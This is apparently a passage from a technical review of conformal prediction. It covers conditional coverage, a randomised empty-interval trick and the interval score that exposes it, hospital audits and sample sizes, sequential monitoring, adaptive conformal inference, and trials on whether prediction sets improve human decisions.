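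Chen and Li give another reason why conditional coverage can be poor. Quantile regression penalises errors in the interval's limits, but an error of a given size affects coverage more where outcomes are concentrated. If 95% intervals are too short by 0.1 million kroner at each end, coverage falls to about 86% for modern flats, whose valuation errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 million, but only to about 93% for older flats, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 million. Chen and Li therefore give more weight in training to cases where outcomes are dense near the limit. They report much better conditional coverage on a range of real data sets with many features.

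### Narrower intervals by returning nothing

Returning empty sets at random, the trick described earlier for classification, can also make regression intervals narrower on average. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* gives an example with two doctors who predict patients' recovery times. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years", which is right 60% of the time. Bob tells a random three quarters of patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero years". He is also right 0.75 × 80% = 60% of the time, but his intervals average 3.75 years. Bob therefore matches Alice on coverage and scores better on width, even though a quarter of his patients get a useless answer.

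In general, the trick gives an ordinary interval with probability p, at the higher level (1 − α)/p, and otherwise an empty set or a single point. If W(u) is the average width needed for coverage u, the trick reduces the average width when

p × W((1 − α)/p) < W(1 − α).

For the trick to work, width divided by coverage has to be smaller at the higher coverage level. It works for the doctors because 5/0.8 = 6.25 is less than 4/0.6 = 6.67. It never works for constant-width intervals if the errors are normal and centred on zero, because each extra percentage point of coverage then requires a larger increase in width than the one before.

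The trick can narrow the average interval when a model is systematically wrong. If predictions are always about 10 units too low, a symmetric interval must extend about 10 units before it covers anything, but going from 90% to 95% coverage then takes little extra width. The researchers created this bias in ten real data sets by adding a constant to the outcomes, and the trick narrowed the average interval on nine of them. On Concrete Strength, with an added constant of 5, the average width fell from 10.3 to 9.9 while coverage stayed near 90%. Almost all of that width came from the added bias, so the experiment shows that the trick is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed with a well-fitted model.

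Measures of conditional coverage based on the features can't detect the trick, because the empty intervals are spread at random over all kinds of case. If the original intervals have correct conditional coverage, so do the new ones. The paper's check on how much the output changes between runs is called interval stability:

interval stability = average over cases of (variance of the width when the method is rerun on the same case).

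The calibration data stay fixed between runs. For the same patient, Alice's variance across runs is zero and Bob's is 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² = 4.7, which is a standard deviation of about 2.2 years.

Some legitimate methods also have high values because they retrain a network to estimate each case's difficulty, so their widths change between runs. On the data set of blog posts, one such method had a value of 1.41, compared with 1.23 for the trick. The trick can also be changed to have a value of zero. A developer could use the last digit of a record number to choose which cases get empty intervals, so that every rerun gave the same result. Grouping the test cases by interval width would reveal this version too, since the group with zero width would have almost no coverage.

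The interval score, which penalises each miss by how far the truth falls outside the interval, is a simpler defence against the trick. The table compares constant-width 90% intervals with a version of the trick that shrinks 5% of them to a single point at the prediction. Errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so all figures are in standard deviations.

| Errors | Intervals | Average width | Expected interval score |
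|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on zero | ordinary | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Centred on zero | with the trick | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Centred on 10 | ordinary | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| Centred on 10 | with the trick | 22.1 | 32.5 |

When errors are centred on zero, a single point has an expected score of 16, because it misses every outcome and the multiplier for a 90% interval is 20. When errors are centred on 10, the trick reduces the average width, but each single point scores 200, so the overall score gets much worse.

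The same will happen with any constant-width method that has the right coverage. Because of the multiplier 2/α, no other constant width or random mixture of widths has a better expected score. In the biased example, the right way to narrow the intervals is to add 10 to every prediction, which reduces the average width from 22.6 to 3.3 and the score from 23.5 to 4.1.

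## What should be checked before relying on a model's intervals in use?

The most important check is coverage on the user's own recent cases. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that predicts how many days patients will stay after an operation. A company built the model on another hospital's records, and the model's 90% intervals contained 90% of the stays in a random test split of those records.

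This result applies to other patients from the same records, but it is weak evidence about coverage at a hospital with different operations and discharge rules. In the steel data described earlier, coverage fell from 91% on a random split to 38% on new sources. The buyer can ask the company to test the intervals on several hospitals kept out of training and report the coverage for each.

Medical studies have often tested these methods on benchmarks but not in clinical practice. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers that used conformal prediction in clinical applications, most of them done without input from practising clinicians. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* recommends the method for quality assurance in medical AI, but acknowledges that it did not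 test the method on new patients as they arrived (prospective validation).

### A local audit

The hospital can run the model in the background and count how many stays fall outside their intervals. Staff shouldn't see the intervals during the audit, because a predicted discharge date could influence the real one.

The number of patients needed depends on how small a fall in coverage the hospital wants to detect. If coverage should be c₀ and the hospital wants to notice a fall to c₁, it needs about

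n = [1.645 × √(c₀(1 − c₀)) + 0.842 × √(c₁(1 − c₁))]² / (c₀ − c₁)².

The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives (0.493 + 0.301)²/0.05², or about 250 patients. Detecting a fall to 80% requires about 70 patients, while detecting a fall to 88% requires almost 1,500.

With 250 patients, the hospital should expect 25 misses if coverage is 90% and 37 or 38 if it is 85%. Because misses are whole numbers, no cut-off matches the formula exactly. An alarm at 33 misses would detect the fall in coverage 81% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Raising the cut-off to 34 would lower the detection rate to 76% and the false-alarm rate to about 4%.

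A small audit is easy to pass. With 30 patients, a 5% test fails the model only if there are at least seven misses, and a model with 85% coverage would have fewer than seven misses 85% of the time. A cautious buyer could instead reject the model unless the audit shows that coverage is above 85%. If true coverage is 90%, the audit needs about 280 patients to have an 80% chance of showing this.

Coverage needs to be counted separately in each subgroup. If emergency patients make up a tenth of all operations, the hospital needs about 2,500 patients to get 250 emergencies. Testing several subgroups also makes false alarms more likely, and with five separate subgroups tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 23%. Testing each at the 1% level lowers this chance to about 5%, but raises the number of patients needed per subgroup from 250 to 400.

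If the model fails the audit, the hospital can use the same 250 patients to recalibrate it. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that conformal prediction remains valuable in medicine when the calibration set is large enough. With 250 calibration cases, true coverage has a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points and about a 6% chance of being below 87%. After recalibrating, the hospital needs new patients for another audit, because the new intervals will cover about 90% of the old patients by construction.

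### Late and missing outcomes

An early count leaves out many of the long stays, which can make coverage look too high. Suppose 38 of the 250 stays will eventually fall outside their intervals, so coverage will be 85%. After two weeks, 210 patients have gone home, and 13 of their stays fell outside the intervals, so coverage among them is 94%. The other 25 misses are among the 40 patients still in hospital.

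The hospital should therefore choose the group of patients in advance and wait until it can score all of them. It doesn't have to wait for every discharge, because a patient who has stayed past the interval's upper limit already counts as a miss.

Some outcomes stay unknown. Suppose 50 of the 250 patients moved to other hospitals, which didn't report when the patients went home. If the intervals covered 180 of the other 200 stays, observed coverage is 90%. But coverage for all 250 could be anywhere from 72%, if the intervals missed all 50 unknown stays, to 92%, if they covered all 50. A larger audit with the same share of missing outcomes would leave this range just as wide. Tracing a random sample of the transferred patients would help much more.

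Models that suggest diagnoses have a similar problem if doctors order a definitive test only when they suspect a disease. The audit then leaves out the other patients, for whom the model may be least reliable.

### Monitoring after adoption

Coverage can fall later, for example if the hospital changes its discharge rules. Tracking coverage over the most recent cases is a simple way to notice a drop. Volkov and colleagues suggest investigating when this rolling coverage falls below a threshold such as 85%, but they did not establish how often this would cause false alarms.

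If cases are independent and true coverage is 90%, a window of 100 patients has a 4% chance of showing coverage below 85%. A hospital with 2,000 operations a year has 20 separate windows, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 56%. The chance is higher if staff check after every patient. Separate windows of 250 patients reduce the yearly chance to about 5%, but new problems then take longer to detect.

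Sequential tests allow constant checking without this build-up of false alarms. In one kind, the hospital bets against the model, starting with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplying it by 1.5 after each miss and by 0.944 after each hit. If true coverage is 90%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often staff check.

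If coverage is 85% from the start, the stake takes about 250 patients to reach 20, and at 70% coverage it takes about 40. A later fall takes longer to detect because the stake has shrunk by then. After 500 patients with 90% coverage, a fall to 85% would typically take almost 700 more patients to trigger the alarm. Restarting the test every few months avoids this, but each restart adds a risk of a false alarm.

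*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses a betting test to monitor language-model systems that retrieve documents. It proves, under some further conditions, that late outcomes don't break the guarantee if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes. Length of stay doesn't meet this condition, because the delay is the outcome. The hospital could instead score every patient at a fixed time, such as 30 days after the operation, when nearly all lengths of stay are known.

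### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of only raising an alarm, a system can adjust its intervals as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit. It replaces the fixed α of conformal prediction with a value αₜ that changes after every case:

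αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size the user chooses. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which is the ratio of hits to misses at 90% coverage.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns the whole number line, which can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the method returns an empty interval, which always misses, so αₜ falls. It can therefore never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, and after T cases

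|share of misses − α| = |αₜ₊₁ − α₁| / (γT) ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT), with t = T.

This limit holds for any sequence of outcomes, exchangeable or not, but it can be very loose. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it is 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 points after 10,000. Raising γ to 0.05 lowers the limit to 1.9 points after 1,000 patients. But three misses in a row would then take αₜ from 0.1 to below 0, and the next patient would get an infinitely wide interval.

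Like marginal coverage, the guarantee is only an average, so it doesn't promise good coverage for emergency patients or in any particular month.

Cho and Matteson tested for this weakness on four series: bike rentals, river flow, electricity demand and air pollution. They applied the adaptive method to 80% intervals for forecasts from three pretrained models. Overall coverage was good, mostly between 77% and 81%, compared with 66% to 83% for the models' own intervals. But in all 36 combinations of series, model and forecast horizon, coverage over windows of 100 forecasts was further from 80% with the adaptive method than without it. For electricity demand one to four steps ahead with the Chronos model, the typical distance was 15 percentage points with the adaptive method and 8 without it, compared with about 4 from chance alone.

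One likely reason is that the method reacts only to whether an interval missed, not to how far. Cho and Matteson's method also uses the size of recent errors, so one very large error widens the next interval a lot. It reduced the distance in the electricity example to 6 points. They also tried other step sizes for the adaptive method, but none consistently came close to their method's results.

Late outcomes slow the adjustment further. If the hospital operates on 20 patients a day and outcomes arrive ten days later, 200 patients get intervals before the first miss can change later intervals. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that a related method keeps its long-run guarantee when outcomes arrive up to D rounds late, but some constants in the guarantee become D times as large. The method discards outcomes that arrive later than that. *Capacity-Constrained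 Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can't track every pending prediction and must choose which ones to follow and for how long.

### Do prediction sets improve people's decisions?

Correct coverage is useful only if it helps someone make better decisions. Experiments testing whether it does have mostly used classification, so suppose the hospital's model now lists possible diagnoses.

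Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks and was given no help, the model's top three answers, or conformal sets. The top-three answers and the conformal sets had about the same coverage, which participants knew. The table gives the effect on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation between people.

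| Task | Stated coverage (%) | Average size of conformal sets | Effect against no help | Effect against top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 94 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 92 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of names in sentences | 98 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six effects are medium to large and statistically significant. However, conformal sets did not consistently make people faster. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than people who had its help, so a user would have done better by accepting that answer.

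Larger sets were less useful. In a follow-up with 50 new people, the researchers increased the average size of the emotion sets from 2.5 to 2.8, and people's accuracy fell from 59% to 57%. People were most accurate when the set contained a single answer, which happened less often with the larger average size. People also did worse with the sets than without them on several kinds of object that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries.

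A second trial tested whether the sets help all groups equally. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, recruited 600 people to identify occupations from photographs or biographies, or emotions from voices. For each group shown in the data, they calculated how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer. The table gives the improvement for the most-helped group divided by that for the least-helped group, so 1 means equal benefit.

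| Task | Groups | Ratio with ordinary sets | Ratio with equal coverage for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice | gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. The researchers think this happened because groups that are harder to predict need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets help people less. In the photograph task, the gap in average set size between age groups grew from 0.8 to 3.2 classes. The researchers recommend equalising set size instead.

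However, set size can't be the whole explanation. The trial also included a non-conformal method whose sets for the biographies were almost the same size for women and men, yet its ratio of largest to smallest improvement was 1.34. Chance may also contribute, because this ratio can never be less than 1. The result is still a good reason for a hospital to check decisions as well as coverage in each group. It doesn't show that a group with low coverage is better off, especially if the missing diagnoses are dangerous.

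Another design choice is whether people may answer outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people classifying noisy images. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could answer outside it, across the whole range of competitive coverage levels. But people restricted to the set will always be wrong when it omits the true answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, found a trade-off between average accuracy and harm, where harm means that someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong. A doctor who recognises a rare disease should probably be free to diagnose it even if the set leaves it out.

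It may also be better to show the sets only some of the time. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, trained a system to predict when help would improve a person's answer. In two studies with 545 participants, they compared it with letting people choose when to ask for help. On noisy images, where the help was a 95% conformal set, accuracy was 80% when the system chose and 77% when people did, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. On a task of spotting fraudulent emails, where the help was a single suggested label, accuracy did not differ significantly (82% and 83%). In earlier data on the same email task, always showing the label lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%.

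### Coverage or decisions?

Kompa and colleagues argue that coverage is the right measure to report because clinicians can readily understand it. Doctors need no training to understand "the list contains the right diagnosis 95% of the time", whereas few have an intuition for a particular calibration error or Brier score. Kompa and colleagues did not test this on clinicians, but the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues offers some support. People in that trial chose an answer from the conformal sets about as often as the stated coverage justified (for example, 95% of the time when coverage was 94%).

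A doctor may understand a prediction set's coverage level and still not know how to act on the set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues for judging uncertainty information by the decisions it supports, and points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. Suppose a doctor should order a scan whenever the probability of a brain haemorrhage is above 2%. A 90% set might include haemorrhage when its probability is 30% and omit it when its probability is 5%, but the patient needs a scan in both cases. Similarly, a 90% interval from three to nine days doesn't tell a hospital the probability that a patient will stay longer than a week.

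Experts may also be unconvinced by a prediction set that has correct coverage. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with several experts' labels for the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely.

Coverage is a good measure for the people who audit the model, because it can show that a stated probability is wrong. The hospital should also give the doctors who use the model the probabilities of the outcomes that would change treatment, and check those probabilities on local patients too.
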